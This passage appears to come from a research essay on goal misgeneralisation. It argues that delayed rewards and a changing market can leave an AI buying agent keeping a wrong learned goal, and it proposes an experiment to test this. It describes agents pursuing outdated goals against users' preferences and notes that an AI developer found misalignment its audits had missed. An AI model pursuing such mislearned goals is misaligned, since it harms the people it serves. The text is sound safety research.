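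Whether drift separates the goals depends on what changes. A rent increase doesn't separate them, but a competitor opening beside the small customers does. Shah and colleagues point out that many features never vary in training and so can become part of a learned goal unnoticed. They imagine an assistant that, before the pandemic, books restaurants for Alice's dinners with friends. Once the pandemic starts, it keeps booking them although it knows she would prefer a video call.

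The world can also change merely because the agent runs for longer. In another of their experiments, an agent collected apples for reward and shields for protection against monsters. It trained in episodes of 25 steps, when monsters were almost always around. In tests lasting 200 steps, it often destroyed all the monsters but kept collecting shields, so it missed apples. Agents that trained for 100 steps didn't have this problem. A buyer trained on ninety-day quarters could similarly pick up habits that only make sense over ninety days.

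Late correction prolongs the damage, and it may also work less well. Shah and colleagues trained an agent that got reward for chopping trees, which grew back more slowly when fewer were left. The agent learned and acted in the same world, which was never reset. While it was still bad at chopping, getting faster always increased its reward. It then cut down almost everything, got almost no reward for a long time and eventually learned to leave enough trees standing. When the researchers set the minimum regrowth rate to zero, the trees never grew back, and the agent could not use the lesson. The rewards in this experiment were immediate, but the evidence that fast chopping was a mistake came late.

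In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) studied what remains of an early goal after retraining. Their agents learned to reach an object of one shape and colour in a maze, and most then learned to reach a different one. The researchers offered each agent 276 pairs of objects and recorded its choices. Agents still favoured features of their original object after the second round of training, even when those features no longer earned reward. If the two training objects shared a feature, the agents valued it more and learned less about the new feature.

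Retraining could therefore correct the buyer's orders in the new market while leaving a preference that returns when an unfamiliar kind of customer signs up. But the experiment used small image-based networks, and every round of training lasted 3 million steps. It doesn't show that an extra two months of stale rewards would make an old goal harder to remove.

The last premise holds for any deployed agent whose results come late, although a cap on pending short deliveries limits the loss. Testing before deployment offers only partial protection. In an assessment of cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release audits had not led it to expect misalignment as severe as it later found. It has since added tests that target the behaviour directly.

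The premises make it plausible that a wrong goal will last longer and do more damage when rewards are late. They don't establish that delay and drift produce wrong goals more often than immediate rewards would. Outdated facts alone can explain the buyer's losses, and the trainer should check that explanation first because doing so takes only one memo.

### Why a changing world could help

Drift may also prevent wrong goals, because a narrow rule stops earning reward when conditions vary. Langosco and colleagues greatly improved their CoinRun agent by placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with coins placed anywhere in the last fifth of each level, and the agent then found coins everywhere. In the experiments of Abdel Sadek and colleagues, a simulated mouse in a maze learned the right goal once the right and wrong goals called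 for different behavior in about 10% of training levels, and 1% was enough in one of their three games.

Some evidence from language models supports this. When Kutasov and colleagues added tools and more varied instructions to simple chat tasks, the model's behaviour in the fictional dilemmas improved faster, although no task required the tools. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) reports that adding small amounts of irrelevant content to an agent's observations helped its skills carry over to unfamiliar tasks. Reasoning step by step also helped on unfamiliar tasks, though it didn't raise success on the training tasks. But that work measured skills, which an agent can also use to pursue the wrong goal.

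Variation helps only if it makes the goals conflict. Langosco and colleagues varied where the cheese lay within a region at the upper right corner of a maze, but their agent kept heading for the corner until that region was quite large. A market that shifts slightly every week might likewise leave the small-customer rule intact.

The variation also has to be in the training data, and when rewards arrive late, the most recent change never is. With a ten-week wait and twelve weeks of history, results from the new market don't reach 10% of the data until about eleven weeks after the competitor opens. The buyer would have plenty of older examples if competitors opened and closed every few months, but it has no examples of a single lasting change until the damage has begun.

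This conflicts with the earlier advice on how much history to use. A short window keeps the facts current but discards the variety that keeps the agent from learning narrow rules. The trainer can get some of both by keeping older results with a description of the market at the time. The buyer can then learn that customers with a competitor nearby leave more often, instead of learning one average for all markets.

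A simulator can deliberately supply the rare levels where the right and wrong goals conflict. Abdel Sadek and colleagues used training methods that keep choosing levels with high regret, the gap between the best possible reward and what the agent earned. An agent that pursues the wrong goal has high regret exactly where the goals conflict, so training concentrates on those levels. The strongest version worked at every positive share of conflicting levels they tried, down to one in 100,000, but it had the advantage of being able to calculate the best possible reward in each maze. When it had to estimate that reward in the game with keys and chests, it did worse than ordinary training on random levels.

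The method also needs correct rewards in those rare situations, and the wholesaler's simulator has to rely on guesses about how customers would react to a new competitor.

### An experiment that would settle it

No published experiment appears to vary delay and drift together in language model agents and then measure the goal they learned. SMB Bench, by Bansal and colleagues, comes closest, since some of its quarters combine delayed customer losses with a supplier that becomes unreliable. But it records profits and actions, which may not reveal the goal an agent learned, because several goals could produce the same orders.

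A suitable experiment could train copies of one open model in a simulated wholesaler where, at first, only small customers tolerate shortages. There would be three versions of the market:

- nothing changes;
- halfway through, a competitor opens beside the small customers and stays;
- competitors open and close in different areas, so that the patient customers are sometimes small and sometimes large.

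In each market, half the copies would get stale rewards and half current ones. All of them would train on sixty-day-old actions, so policy staleness would be the same. The stale reward for a short delivery is what it earned at the time, while the current reward is what the simulator calculates it would earn in today's market.

The researchers would then run the four tests on frozen copies twice. The first time is sixty days after the competitor opens, when the copies with outdated rewards have learned nothing from the new market. The second is when those copies have received as many rewards from the new market as the other copies had at the first test. If the difference between the groups has disappeared by then, the delay only postponed learning. If it remains, the sixty days of outdated rewards made the old rule harder to unlearn.

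The explanations predict different results. If outdated facts are the whole problem, copies with stale rewards will make more short deliveries, but the difference will disappear once they have current figures. If the argument about risk is right, more of them will keep short-shipping small customers after the lasting change even with current figures, and the gap will remain at the later test. If variety protects against narrow rules, copies from the third market will follow the small-customer rule less often than copies from the unchanged market, even with stale rewards.

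The number of training runs matters more than the number of orders, because each run may learn a different rule. Suppose the share of orders that follow the rule varies between runs with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. With 20 runs in each of the six groups, the difference between two groups would have a standard error of about six points, so a gap of 13 points would be unlikely to arise by chance. At the $600 that Bansal and colleagues spent on one short training run, 120 runs would cost $72,000. But four updates may be too few for any rule to form. The researchers should first check that copies in the unchanged market learn to short-ship small customers, because otherwise there would be no wrong goal for delay or drift to affect.
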